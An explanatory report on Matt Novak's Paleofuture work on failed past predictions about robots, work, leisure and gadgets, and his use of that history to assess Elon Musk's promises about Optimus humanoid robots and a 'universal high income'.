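# Matt Novak's Paleofuture and what failed predictions say about AI promises

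## Matt Novak and his case against trusting predictions

Matt Novak is an American journalist who collects old predictions about the future and reports on new ones. Since 2007 he has written Paleofuture, a blog about how people in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries imagined the future. He also covers technology and politics for the news site Gizmodo. Novak calls a future that people imagined in the past a "paleofuture", whether or not it comes true. One example is the flying car that many Americans expected after the Second World War. His wider subject is futurism, which here means the practice of describing or promising a technological future, not the Italian art movement.

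Technology companies now make very large promises about artificial intelligence (AI) and humanoid robots, and Novak often answers by pointing out that earlier generations heard much the same. The strength of that answer depends on exactly what he is claiming. He has never set this out in one place or published a formal method, so his position has to come from interviews, blog posts and news articles spanning more than fifteen years.

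### From a class blog to Gizmodo

Novak started the blog in 2007 for a writing class at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee (UWM). It drew 30,000 hits in its first two weeks, according to UWM's profile *Future shock* (2012). Novak said in the profile that it succeeded because nobody else was covering the subject. He soon came across *Yesterday's Tomorrows*, a book by the historians Joseph Corn and Brian Horrigan that accompanied a 1984 museum exhibition in Washington about past American visions of the future. The book helped convince him that the topic deserved serious work, he told Cristina Preda in a 2015 interview, also titled *Yesterday's Tomorrows*. Horrigan later gave him material from the exhibition, including letters by the designer Buckminster Fuller.

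The historian Adam Crymble described Novak's early posts in *A Model Primary Source Blog* (2010). Novak reproduced an old article or picture, transcribed the important parts where needed, and added a short comment on its context. He told Crymble that his most popular posts were the "wildly inaccurate" ones. That gave him a reason to look for failures, which matters to anyone drawing conclusions from the archive. But the Irish Times noted that his commentary also covered what the old visions got right.

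Smithsonian magazine approached Novak in late 2011 and took on the blog, and he quit his job at a marketing firm to write full time. He also wrote for BBC Future, The Daily and Pacific Standard. In May 2013 he moved the blog to Gizmodo, along with every earlier post. He told his old readers in *The Paleofuture Blog Has Moved to Gizmodo* that he would remain its only author. Most of his material came from his own collection, which he said on Gizmodo included comic strips, press photographs, toy rayguns and Space Age lunchboxes.

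Paleofuture now has its own site, paleofuture.com, separate from Gizmodo. The blog catalogue ooh.directory counted nine posts there in June 2023 and five in March 2024. Novak has since closed its paid newsletter and refunded the subscribers. His work for Gizmodo has turned to current events. In July 2026 he covered an interview with Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, and on 2 December he reported on the California governor's overtures to technology executives in *Gavin Newsom Wants Big Tech Back in the Democratic Fold*. He still draws on old predictions. *Kids of 2026 Make Futuristic Predictions* (2026) compares what ten-year-olds now expect of 2050 with what American children of the 1970s expected of 2000.

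### What he told The Verge in 2012

Novak explained his doubts most concisely to the technology site The Verge in July 2012. In *5 Minutes on The Verge*, Laura June asked him why people have been so consistently bad at imagining the future.

Novak argues that one person or a small group can make a film, novel or comic strip about the future, but it takes a whole society to build the real one, and even the people building it do not know what it will look like. For the same reason, he has little patience with stories about lone inventors, and in 2013 he gave a talk on that myth at the South by Southwest festival, using Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla as examples. An engineer may understand a machine perfectly and still have no idea whether millions of other people will want it or what they will do with it. This is a strong objection to any detailed picture of life in a distant year. It is weaker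 against narrow, short-term forecasts, such as the price of a component next year, because they depend on fewer people's choices.

Novak then argued that small changes can upset predictions. If pleated plastic shorts became the fashion of 2020, he said, a designer's drawing of that year's car might look ridiculous, however sound the engineering. He compared the shorts to the flap of a butterfly's wings, a tiny cause with large and unforeseeable effects. In his view, even the greatest visionaries have failed to predict the minor changes that make a phone successful, revive a city or bring down a government. A forecaster can therefore get the broad trend right and still miss the outcome people care about.

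The shorts example is invented, but Novak gave a real one, the flying car, when June asked about a technology that people had once thought certain. The country had gone from the horse and buggy to the moon in less than a century, so flying cars felt inevitable to many young people after the war. Their mistake was to extrapolate from one line of progress to a product that also depended on many other things.

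June also asked whether people had become better or worse at imagining the future. Novak replied that futurology, the study of the future, had sought recognition as a serious academic field in the 1970s, but that he knew of no evidence of any improvement. He thought the people of 1900 foresaw 1930 about as well as the people of 1970 foresaw 2000, "which is to say, not very good". The comparison is fair in that both spans are thirty years, but Novak offered it only as an impression. He had not tested it, which would require gathering predictions from 1900 and 1970 regardless of how they turned out, deciding in advance what counts as a success, and scoring them all. Knowing of no evidence that forecasters have improved is also weaker than having evidence that they have not.

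When June asked for predictions that had come true, Novak argued that nobody has ever been "correct", because something about even the closest prediction is always slightly off. Three years later he gave Preda the example of the video phone, which did arrive, but in a form that few people had expected. Whether that counts as a hit, he said, is "in the eye of the beholder". He has a point, since a lenient reader can find a hit in almost any old magazine. But no prediction could meet his standard, because every description of the future leaves something out or gets some detail wrong, and a forecast with those flaws can still be useful to a person who has to plan. Novak has since used a gentler standard. In the 2026 article on children's predictions, he wrote that bionic limbs have advanced tremendously, and that in many respects the future those children of 1976 imagined has already arrived.

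When June asked what the future will be like, Novak said he had no idea, but he challenged people to consider that it might be more of the same, the future they expect least often. He thought this just as likely as a technological utopia or the collapse of civilisation. He had already written in Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Seen the [retro]Future*, when the blog moved there, that the status quo was the one vision of the future he had never encountered. Part of the explanation must be that a prediction of no change makes a poor magazine cover, so few would survive for a collector to find. Novak based his view on history, telling UWM that he did not believe in the exponential growth of technology because changes that permanently alter life, like the telegraph or flight, come along less often than people think.

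"More of the same" is also a forecast, and it fits poorly with his view that small surprises keep reshaping the world. Novak seems to have meant it as a corrective to people who consider only the extremes. In the same interview, he predicted that paper and digital media would coexist well into the future, because radio had not killed newspapers and television had not killed radio. Each older medium had adapted and kept what it did best. This is reasoning by historical analogy, which judges a present claim by what became of similar claims in the past. Novak thus used history to predict the future a few minutes after explaining how badly people predict it. The two positions are compatible if the past is a better guide to what will disappoint or persist than to what will be new. He did not say so, however, and his later writing about AI relies heavily on the same kind of reasoning.

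### Reading old futures for hopes and fears

A reader can learn more from a prediction about the person who made it than about the future. Novak was always interested in more than accuracy, which for long stretches was not his main interest. In *The Paleofuture Blog Is 7 Years Old Today*, an anniversary post on Gizmodo, he called accuracy a jumping-off point. He wrote that checking whether an old prediction came true is fun, but that it is more interesting to ask why somebody made it and what people at the time were excited or terrified about.

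He explained how this works in a 2013 interview with the blog Education Futures, Paul Zenke's *Matt Novak takes us on a Paleofuture look into our hopes and fears*. One of his examples was the meal pill, a complete dinner in a tablet. Novak traced the idea, which now looks like silly space-age food science, to feminist novels of the late nineteenth century, whose writers wanted to free women from kitchen drudgery. The prediction failed, but a historian can still learn a good deal from it because it records a complaint about who did the housework, in a form light enough for readers who might have resisted a lecture.

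Novak's other example is public support for the Apollo programme. He told Education Futures that approval rose above 51% of adults only once, right after the first moon landing. Many Americans, however, now remember the whole country supporting the programme in the 1960s. Novak's theory is that the people who now tell this story were children then, and that their nostalgia has coloured it. He concluded that people should be sceptical of any attempt to classify an entire generation.

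That lesson is a problem for his stated aim of learning about "any given generation's greatest hopes and darkest fears". If a generation does not think alike, a comic strip or an advertisement is evidence about the people who made it and perhaps those who bought it, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. Polling corrected the legend of Apollo, whereas cheerful space-age magazines would have confirmed it. Novak admitted to Preda that he falls every day into the trap of treating an era's dominant vision as the only one. For instance, while many architects of the early twentieth century dreamed of ever taller cities, Frank Lloyd Wright was planning in the 1930s to spread people out across the land.

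The Center for the Future of Museums' *Futurist Friday* (2011) recommended Paleofuture partly because it is funny and partly because laughing at other people's blind spots can make readers aware of their own. If old predictions reflect the wishes and worries of the people who made them, predictions about AI presumably do too.

### Three arguments in one

In these interviews and his recent articles, Novak makes three arguments that are easy to confuse. He does not separate them himself, but this report does because each needs different evidence, and any one could be wrong even if the others are right.

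The argument of the Verge interview is that forecasts are unreliable, whether they come from pessimists or optimists, disinterested scholars or salesmen. The way to test this is to compare many forecasts with what happened.

**Promises recur, and they often help to sell something.** *Robot Vanna, Trashy Presidents and Steak as Health Food*, a post on Novak's Smithsonian Magazine blog about a 1988 Samsung campaign, observed that advertisers love to use futurism to make their products look forward-thinking. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Most Ridiculous Lie* (2025) argued that people have heard for generations that machines will do all the work, and that Tesla, which makes a humanoid robot, has much to gain if the public believes it now. Neither repetition nor a sales motive proves a promise false. A seller can be right about the product, and the children of 1976 and 2026 made similar predictions with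 nothing to sell. Repeated promises can also come true. Novak dates the idea of adding robotic parts to the body to the 1920s at the latest, and in his 2026 article, about a century later, he judged it largely fulfilled. A long run of disappointments is a reason to ask whether circumstances have changed, as they sometimes have.

**Technology does not distribute its own benefits.** Novak made this argument most directly in *Elon Musk*, an August 2026 article about Musk's promise of a "universal high income", a future in which AI and robots make everyone well off without having to work. Novak replied that such an income can come only through political means. He argued that work is already automated to a degree that would astonish an American of 1826, but the poor received food aid and medical cover only because governments created the programmes. The idea goes back to his earlier interviews.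 He told Education Futures that all technology is a tool, and when Preda asked why Americans had stopped dreaming of shorter working hours, he talked about culture, the wealth gap and the role of government in matters like parental leave. But he also told Crymble he truly believed that technology can improve people's lives.

This last argument applies even if forecasters are right. If Tesla delivered on schedule every robot Musk has promised, somebody would still own the robots, and Novak's question about who gets the income would still be open.

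## What old predictions about robots, work and gadgets show

Novak supports these arguments mostly with old newspaper articles, comic strips, advertisements and television episodes whose predictions can now be checked. Judging from the articles, he usually starts by finding an old promise that resembles something in the news and dating it. He then identifies who made it and what, if anything, they were selling. Finally, he compares the promise with what happened and sets the result beside the present claim. In many posts he takes only the first step or two and leaves the rest to readers.

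### Robot teachers

Novak traced the idea of the robot teacher in an article and an interview. He began with *The Jetsons*, an American cartoon series of 1962–63 about a family living a hundred years later. In one episode, a malfunctioning robot called Ms. Brainmocker teaches the family's son. Novak looked for the serious promises behind the joke in *The Jetsons Get Schooled*, published in Smithsonian magazine.

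The earliest promise in the article dates from 25 May 1958, when Arthur Radebaugh's Sunday comic strip *Closer Than We Think* showed children at push-button consoles. Radebaugh took the plan from Simon Ramo of the California Institute of Technology. Ramo wanted films and tabulating machines to teach each child at an individual pace, while skilled teachers reviewed the records and helped where necessary. Radebaugh gave no date and wrote only of "tomorrow's schools". The plan was meant to address a real shortage, as the baby boom was filling classrooms faster than schools could find teachers.

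Companies already had teaching machines to sell. By August 1960 a survey had counted at least 25 kinds in American classrooms. U.S. Industries released its Autotutor that year. Students pressed buttons to answer questions and received a printed score, according to Hack Education (2019), a blog about education technology. Visitors to the New York World's Fair of 1964–65 could try the Autotutor, and the souvenir book advertised that it could even teach workers to use other automated machines. The National Education Association (NEA), which represented teachers and so had its own interest in the matter, assured anxious parents in 1960 that the machines would take over routine tasks and leave teachers more time for each child, but would not do the main teaching.

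Whether the "robot teacher" prediction failed depends on which version the reader judges. Novak wrote that fast-talking humanoid robots had yet to enter the classroom, though he allowed that the Jetsons' 2063 was still fifty years away. His verdict applies only to the cartoon version. Ramo's plan was more accurate, since many children now answer questions on a screen that adjusts to their progress and records it. The NEA came closest, with its forecast of more machines and a human teacher still in charge.

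Novak's present-day example was online learning. He told Education Futures in 2013 that every broadcast medium seemed to have gone through a "wide-eyed techno-optimist stage", after which it disappointed people and they kept the parts that worked. He also gave an older example from 1938, when New York University students gathered in the RCA building to see a classroom of the future with 15 television sets. Given what happened with television, teaching machines and online courses, it is reasonable to expect the next classroom technology to become another aid. But these examples can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because Novak chose them for their similarity.

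### Wealth and leisure by the year 2000

Time's *The Futurists* (25 February 1966) reported that machines would produce so much by 2000 that everyone in the United States would in effect be independently wealthy. By one estimate, even families without work would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars, counting government benefits. Novak posted the passage in Paleo-Future's *What to do with all this leisure time?* (2007), adding only that $40,000 in 1966 was worth just under $250,000 by then. Another estimate in the Time essay was that 10% of the population would work, compared with 40% in 1966. In 2000 most American adults still worked, and families without work had far less than the predicted income.

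Salesmanship explains little of this error. Time drew mainly on research organisations, including Rand, which used its "Delphi" method to question a wide range of experts repeatedly until they nearly agreed. A reader commenting on Novak's post argued that the futurists had overestimated the political will to share what the machines produced, not the machines themselves. Novak makes much the same argument about Musk's universal high income today. That argument explains half of what went wrong, because the Time essay also predicted that computers would replace secretaries and most middle managers. They had not done so by 2000, so there was less idleness to pay for than the forecasters expected.

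Predictions of shorter working hours were even more common. Andrew Yarrow recalls in *Fifty years ago, America's future was limitless. So what happened to optimism?* that Richard Nixon, as vice president in the 1950s, promised a four-day, 30-hour week. Novak found a magazine from August 1965 in which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted a 30-hour week for 1990. In *Automating Hard or Hardly Automating?*, published by Smithsonian magazine, Novak wrote that even the most conservative forecasters assumed push-buttons would shorten the working week. The cartoonists could therefore get a laugh by having George Jetson complain of working "two full hours" in a day. Novak also reproduced French pictures of a robot barber and electric floor-scrubbing in the year 2000. They were reputedly drawn in 1899 for cigarette cards, but he warned that he could not vouch for that story.

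Many of the household machines did arrive. But some scholars argue, as Novak noted in Gizmodo, that they saved less time than expected because standards rose with them, so that a family with a washing machine expects clean clothes every day. The forecasters had assumed that the amount of work would stay the same and that women would stay at home. In Time's essay, a "housewife" of 2000 programs her kitchen computer, and Swinburne University of Technology's *What The Jetsons got right, and very wrong, about the future of work* (2023) lists women's place in the workforce among the things the cartoon got badly wrong.

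### Robot waiters and 3D television

In 1931 a writer promised that kitchen robots would soon cook, serve, collect the bills and clear the dishes in America's $23 billion restaurant business, in a passage Novak reproduced in Paleo-Future (2007). In October 1967 the Biltmore Hotel in Los Angeles showed off a "coffee robot", and Novak writes that the newspapers sounded both excited and terrified. The robot was a Unimate, an industrial arm. A press photograph's caption, reproduced in AllAboutLean's *Unimate pouring coffee*, describes it as "portable" and gives its weight as 3,500 pounds.

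By the 1980s a restaurant in Pasadena, California, had two robots carrying food to customers. Its owner admitted that they often broke down. They stopped whenever someone crossed their path, and moving a chair could disrupt them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Disco-Blasting Robot Waiters of 1980s Pasadena*. A 1985 National Geographic children's book nevertheless said such scenes would become more common. Pouring a cup of coffee for a photographer, as in the 1967 demonstration, requires one movement in a place the engineers have prepared, but a waiter has to cope with whatever customers do to the room. Neither the demonstration nor the book gave any evidence that robots could do that.

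3D television worked as a technology. Asimov had imagined it in 1964, and in 1967 the newsreader Walter Cronkite toured a home of 2001 in a programme that Novak's headline sums up as "3D-TV, Automated Cooking and Robot Housemaids". When manufacturers launched the sets in 2010, they attached numbers and dates to their promises. A senior Sony executive had said that 30 to 50% of the televisions the company sold from April 2012 would be 3D models, according to Gizmodo's *Sony Says Up to Half Its HDTVs Will be 3D in 2012*. Hiroshi Yoshioka, who ran Sony's consumer products group, told broadcasters in 2010 that there was "no question" 3D was the next great entertainment platform. Broadcast, a trade magazine, reported that Sony expected sales of 100 million sets worldwide within three years.

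Americans bought about a million 3D televisions in 2010. The industry expected to sell 6 million in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Electronics Show* (2011). 3D sets accounted for 23% of American spending on televisions in 2012 but only 8% by 2016, according to figures from the research firm NPD in ChannelNews' *3D TV Is No More As LG And Sony Cease Production*. LG and Sony, the last two big makers to offer 3D, dropped it in 2017, CNET reported in *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead*.

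The 23% is high for a product remembered as a flop. A manufacturer can decide to put 3D into half its sets, so Sony's forecast about its own products was partly a statement of its plans, but it couldn't control whether families would wear the glasses. Novak has used 3D television as a lesson about claims that a technology is inevitable, and it is a good example. But in the same Los Angeles Times report, Samsung executives expected American sales of internet-connected televisions to rise from 2.5 million to 9 million in a year. They had just as strong a motive to exaggerate, yet connected sets are now standard.

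### Predictions that came close

The videophone had a longer record of failure than any of these. Promoters had been announcing it since the first television experiments in the 1920s, Novak wrote in Smithsonian magazine's *Future Calling*, and did so again at the New York World's Fairs of 1939 and 1964. AT&T brought a working model to the 1964 fair. The company's historian later called the videophone "the most famous failure" in the history of its telephone system, according to Flashbak. As late as 1993, AT&T made a film in which a traveller gets off a plane and looks for a video payphone.

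Then, in Novak's words, the videophone was "suddenly just here". People got cameras in the computers and phones they were buying anyway, and video calling became one more program, so they never bought the separate appliance that AT&T had in mind. A sceptic who followed Novak's procedure in 1995 would have found seventy years of broken promises. The sceptic would have been right to doubt the appliance, but might well have wrongly concluded that people did not want to see each other on the telephone at all.

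In his comic strip *Our New Age* for 17 February 1962, Athelstan Spilhaus, a dean at the University of Minnesota, made several good predictions about communication satellites. He forecast that researchers would consult books in the Library of Congress from thousands of miles away, the post would carry only packages, and people would hold video meetings from home. Novak, writing in Gizmodo, called the library prediction "incredibly ahead of its time", since the computer network that preceded the internet was still seven years off. Spilhaus also thought that children would learn at home and go to school only to play, and that satellites might solve the traffic problem. He was wrong about both, and the changes he foresaw took much longer than the "next few years" he allowed.

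Arthur Samuel, an early researcher in artificial intelligence at IBM, also misjudged the date. In 1964 he predicted that by 1984 people would use a terminal to watch any film ever made, for a fee, or to browse the fiction in a central library. He also expected printed libraries to survive only as museum pieces. Novak described him in Gizmodo's *This IBM Scientist Predicted Netflix Before The Internet Even Existed* as "just a bit optimistic about the timeline". Streaming became common more than twenty years after Samuel's date, so his error was longer than the period he was forecasting. His predictions were still a useful guide to where computing was heading, though a film distributor who relied on his date would have prepared far too early.

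Asimov predicted well by promising less than his contemporaries. In a 1964 article about the world of 2014, he wrote that robots would be "neither common nor very good", and he imagined a clumsy, slow-moving robot housemaid at an exhibition. Novak judged this "right on the nose" in Gizmodo's *Asimov’s 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative For 1964*. He argued that Asimov had toned down the popular ideas of the day, for instance by replacing flying cars with vehicles that barely left the ground. But Asimov also predicted that people would telephone colonies on the moon.

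### What a collection of examples can prove

A dated clipping can prove that a promise is old, which refutes anyone who presents it as new. Combined with research into the outcome, it can also show how the promise failed. The Pasadena robot waiters could not do the job reliably. The 3D televisions worked, but too few people cared about them. Household appliances worked and sold well but did not deliver the promised leisure. Someone assessing a new robot can ask separately whether it works reliably, whether enough people want it, and whether it will deliver the promised benefit, since a good answer to one question does not settle the others.

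The clippings can't show how often predictions fail, because fifty failed predictions about robots might come from a hundred predictions or from ten thousand. The examples are also not typical, since the old editors liked exciting predictions and Novak's readers liked wild failures. This is called a selection effect. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher needs a complete list, such as the 100 forecasts in a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. According to Coefficient Giving, a panel of eight experts later scored those forecasts.

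Admirers of a forecaster also choose which predictions to count. When 2014 arrived, NPR called Asimov's predictions "right on" and Business Insider called them "spot on", while Vice judged the article containing them "wildly off" as a whole. Some of the disagreement comes from predictions that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Scientific American classed many of Asimov's as feasible but not commonplace, such as moving pavements, which are found in airports but not on city streets. Verdicts also depend on the year they are made. His prediction of 3D television looked correct in 2014, when shops were selling the sets, but much less so in 2017.

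Novak recognises that such verdicts are subjective. In January 2017 a 1995 passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan spread on Twitter. It described his foreboding of an America that had lost its factories, left powerful technologies in very few hands and slid back into superstition. Novak replied in Gizmodo that the accuracy of predictions is "often a Rorschach test", after the inkblots in which different people see different things, and that a verdict usually reveals a lot about the hopes and fears of the person giving it. ScienceAlert (2017) quoted the remark and compared reading such predictions with reading horoscopes.

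The comparison suits Sagan's passage, which gives no figures and no date more exact than the lifetime of his children or grandchildren. It suits Time's essay much less, because a reader of any temperament can see that jobless American families did not have $30,000 a year in 1966 dollars. Most of Novak's cases fall between these two, and his own verdicts are open to the same doubt. He called Spilhaus "absolutely right" about satellites and said that photographs sent around the world now more often travel through space, but undersea cables carry nearly all the internet traffic between continents.

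### From old errors to new predictions

Gary Westfahl, a science fiction scholar, spelled out the inference that Novak tends to leave implicit. In a 2009 essay for Locus magazine, he proposed to survey the failed predictions of old science fiction, identify the bad assumptions behind them, and reject current predictions that rest on the same assumptions. He named seven such assumptions. The Fallacy of Universal Wealth, for example, is the belief that everyone will be able to afford whatever engineers invent, and the Fallacy of Inevitable Technology is the belief that people will adopt anything that works. This method improves on the complaint that people have heard it all before, because a critic can check whether a new claim depends on one of the assumptions.

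But a prediction that fits a fallacy on Westfahl's list can still be correct, and he dismissed one that came true. In the 1920s the publisher Hugo Gernsback imagined acres of solar panels that turned to face the sun and sent electricity to people's homes. Westfahl called this an example of the Fallacy of Analogy, the belief that people will use a new technology in the same way as an older one, and thought small units on individual buildings much more sensible. Energy companies have since built solar farms like the one Gernsback described in many countries.

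Westfahl then "counter-predicted" that humanity would not spread rapidly through the solar system, fill the world with clones or die in an asteroid impact. He borrowed the technique from Jack Smith, a newspaper columnist who each year denied the tabloids' forecasts, such as Princess Diana entering a nunnery. Smith was always right because he chose outlandish claims, which are nearly always safe to deny. His technique gives little guidance on claims that have a serious chance of coming true. Westfahl also made some positive guesses, including one that Western schools would return to the slide rule, which hasn't happened.

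Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, uses clippings much like Novak's to reassure people. Its history of automation runs decade by decade from the 1920s. In 1931 Albert Einstein blamed machines for the distress of the Depression. In 1955 President Eisenhower said that such fears had troubled people for 150 years and had always proved groundless. In the 1980s the New York Times ran the headline "A Robot is After your Job". Pessimists Archive attributes these fears to the fact that people can easily picture a job disappearing, but not the jobs that nobody has invented yet.

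Novak's archive contains these fears as well. In January 1959 Parade magazine warned that robots would leave only "a privileged few" with the right to work, as Novak recounted in *The Episode Where George Jetson Rages Against the Machine* for Smithsonian magazine. Seven years later Time presented almost the same forecast as good news. Work did not end, so a writer can cite these failed predictions against salesmen who promise a life of leisure, as Novak does, or against workers who fear for their jobs. Both arguments would fail if machines one day took over most work.

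The reassurance also depends on counting total jobs. When sound films arrived in the late 1920s, the musicians who played in cinemas feared losing their work. In 1930 their Music Defense League spent more than $500,000 on a campaign against recorded music, with a robot as the villain. Novak called the campaign futile. But the musicians were right about their own jobs, and new jobs for other people elsewhere in the economy did not restore theirs.

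## Novak on present promises about AI and robots

In 2024 Novak was already pairing new AI products with his historical material. A week after OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with a chatbot, he published a Paleofuture article about the Euphonia, a speaking machine from the 1840s. Earlier that year he had marked the death of Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the "singularity", the idea that machines will become more intelligent than people and that nobody can foresee what happens after that.

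If Vinge was right, old predictions will soon be of little use as a guide. Elon Musk thinks something similar. According to Novak, Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that he knew of no "analogy or metaphor" for the size of the coming change. Most of Novak's recent writing on AI and robots is about Musk, and it uses history to argue against him, though Musk thinks history no longer applies.

### What Musk has promised

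Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2021 and has since said it will do factory work, household chores and even babysitting, according to Gil (2026), in *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week*. At a technology conference in 2024, he said a "universal high income" would support people who no longer needed to work, but he did not explain how it would function. In November 2025, Fortune reported his prediction that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. He said people might still work for pleasure, as some grow vegetables they could buy in a shop. He also guessed that money would eventually "stop being relevant" if AI and robotics kept improving. By July 2026 he had told The Economist that money would not matter in 2036.

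Musk accepts that a government has to act for people to get the income. In April 2026 he wrote on X that payments "via checks issued by the Federal government" were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026). He repeated the idea to The Economist in July, saying that the Treasury should simply send people the money.

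Musk expects no inflation, because robots will increase the supply of goods faster than the government increases the supply of money. The arithmetic can work, because average prices depend roughly on total spending divided by the quantity of goods for sale. If the payments doubled spending while robots multiplied output by ten, prices would fall to a fifth of their old level, but if output rose by only half, they would rise by a third. The plan therefore works only if output grows enough before the payments begin, and people who lose their jobs early will need money sooner than that. Karl Widerquist, who writes on basic income, calls the prediction possible but "wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. He expects that a government would at some point have to hold spending down by other means. Robots also can't increase the supply of everything.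 Musk has said that everyone who wants a penthouse can have one, but the number of penthouses is limited because each building has only one top floor.

Musk's promise combines four claims: robots will be able to do the work, companies will build them on schedule, goods will become abundant, and everyone will get a share. Neither Musk nor Novak divides the promise this way. The division is useful because Novak has good evidence against the schedule and a serious argument about who will get a share, but says much less about the other two claims.

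### Whether the robots will work and arrive on time

Novak leaves open what humanoid robots will eventually be able to do. In his August 2026 article, he granted that they "might be cool and beneficial for many future use cases", whether Tesla or a competitor makes them. His doubts are about the current Optimus. In *Tesla Stock Falls After Elon Musk Frets Over the Difficulty of Building Robots* (2026), he recalled that people had remotely operated the robots that served beer at a 2024 Tesla event, and that Musk had used sped-up video to make Optimus look more agile, a trick Gizmodo had covered. As with the coffee-pouring robot of 1967, these demonstrations showed viewers little about what the machine could do by itself.

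Musk makes the same complaint about his competitors. On a call with investors in July 2026, he said that their impressive demonstrations were preprogrammed or remote controlled, that no humanoid robot could yet do general tasks, and that Optimus would be the first to do so. Novak replied that Optimus was clearly behind the robots of Figure and Boston Dynamics, but he relied on videos those companies had released. If videos are poor evidence of Tesla's progress, the same is true for its rivals, and Novak himself noted that Figure has been accused of using remote control, which its chief executive denies.

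Novak has a much better case on the schedule. In January 2025, Musk said Tesla would have produced about 10,000 robots by the end of the year. Novak lists this among the predictions that have already failed, though he doesn't say how many robots Tesla built. Production in 2026 suggests he is right. Tesla built several hundred robots a week in August 2026, up from a few dozen a week a few months earlier, according to Gil, citing a report by The Information. Building 10,000 in a year takes an average of about 190 a week. Tesla was far below that pace months after Musk's deadline, and reached it by August.

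The robots are late, but Tesla is building them. Its stated goal is now about 20,000 a week, or roughly a million a year. If "several hundred" means 500, Tesla has to increase production fortyfold to meet that goal. Musk has also claimed there will be 10 billion robots by 2040. Reaching that number would take about 700 operations of the size Tesla is aiming for, all running at full speed from the start of 2027.

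On the July call, Musk himself stressed the problems of wear and tear, hand dexterity, and mass-producing a machine in which every part is new. Novak took this as a warning that Optimus might need considerably more time than Musk first promised. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune much the same about robots in general: she agrees with Musk about full automation in the long run but doubts his dates. Robots are still expensive and highly specialised, and after two centuries of improvements to machines, each further gain tends to be harder.

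Novak has, however, made one of Musk's forecasts sound firmer than it was. In his July article on Tesla, he wrote that Musk had spent recent years saying robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and linked to the 2025 Gizmodo article *Elon Musk's Most Ridiculous Lie*. But according to that article, another X user gave the date and calculated that about 20 million machines could replace the 170 million workers in the United States. Musk replied that the estimates were "about right" and that humanoid robots would eventually far outnumber people. He was endorsing someone else's figures, and perhaps the date too, while his own forecast that November allowed 10 to 20 years. Anyone who plans to judge Musk's forecast in 2030 should choose in advance which statement to use.

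### Who gets a share

In the same exchange on X, Musk made the promise that Gizmodo called a lie. Asked how people would live once robots had taken their jobs, he replied that everyone would have a high income and the best of everything, including medical care, food and housing. Gizmodo asked who would run such a system and who would own the robots. Novak may not have written the Gizmodo article. He later cited it as something "we" had published, which could mean only that it appeared on the site.

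Gizmodo argued that the promise was a lie because Musk had led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and wanted to keep "undeserving" people off benefits. The article also cited the leisure forecasts of the 1960s. Musk's record is a good reason to doubt that he would fight for generous payments. But a statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and Gizmodo had no evidence of what Musk believes.

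Novak returned to the inconsistency in August 2026, after Musk shared a post about free grain in ancient Rome. According to the post, the number of recipients grew from 40,000 to 320,000 in under thirty years, and the state still had to provide the grain when the conquests that paid for it stopped. Musk commented that the Romans had "faced the same issues". Novak asked why only the people of the future should get a strong safety net, and what about Musk's robots would create one.

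Musk could answer the objection about cost by saying that Rome had to pay for its grain, whereas robots will make bread for almost nothing. But the post also warned that benefits make people dependent and give political power to whoever distributes them. If Musk accepts the whole post, those warnings count against his own plan, because they would apply even more strongly to a country where everybody lived on a federal payment.

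Novak mainly argues that a universal income needs political action, since two centuries of automation did not by themselves produce Medicare and Medicaid, which pay for health care, or SNAP, which helps people buy food. That history doesn't rule out technology spreading other benefits without government. Most Americans bought their smartphones, which are one of Novak's own examples of progress.

But people buy phones with money, which most of them earn by working, and Musk forecasts that robots will do the work. A person with no wages, savings or benefits can't buy even a one-cent loaf of bread, so somebody would have to give it to them. Novak's argument is therefore stronger in the future Musk describes than it was in the past. Novak doesn't make this point, but it would help him because it doesn't depend on the future resembling the past.

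Musk's call for federal payments answers part of the objection. In August, Novak wrote as though Musk expected robots to deliver the income automatically. Novak did not mention the call, although he had reported Musk's remark about the Treasury a month earlier. The two men now agree that the government would have to pay, but they disagree about whether it would and whether anybody should trust Musk to help.

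Musk was reportedly planning to spend about $200 million to elect Republicans in the 2026 midterms. According to Novak, the party's budget law had taken SNAP benefits from about 4 million people within a year, including 1.5 million children. A government can withdraw a payment it has created. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, told Fortune that even if everyone could see the need for a basic income, finding the political will to pay it would be a separate problem.

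Money is another difficulty. Novak reports that when Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, asked Musk where the revenue would come from, he replied that the government could print money and prices might still fall. His answer avoids the word "tax", but the owners of the robots would still have to give up real goods in exchange for the new money. It is hard to see why they would if money stops mattering in 2036. Musk may mean the payments only for the years before then, which would make his statements consistent but leave open how people get goods afterwards.

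In late July Musk also suggested that he would give away a lot of money before it becomes worthless, as Novak reported in *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?* (2026). On Musk's own forecast, though, owning the machines will matter more than having money, and gifts of cash would not change who owns them. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* remarked that paying people this income was the least he could do, given how much his robots could earn him. It also mentioned OpenAI head Sam Altman's idea for a "Universal Basic Compute", which would give people a share of computing power.

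Other critics object that the payments would be unnecessary. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) argued that AI will not leave people jobless, but that paying them a lot not to work would. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who has advised India's finance ministry, also expects new jobs to appear, and told Musk that the scheme would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", eWeek reported. Lavish payments would do so in an economy like today's, but not necessarily if output grew by "several orders of magnitude", as Musk predicts, because incomes that are high by present standards would then be a small part of the total.

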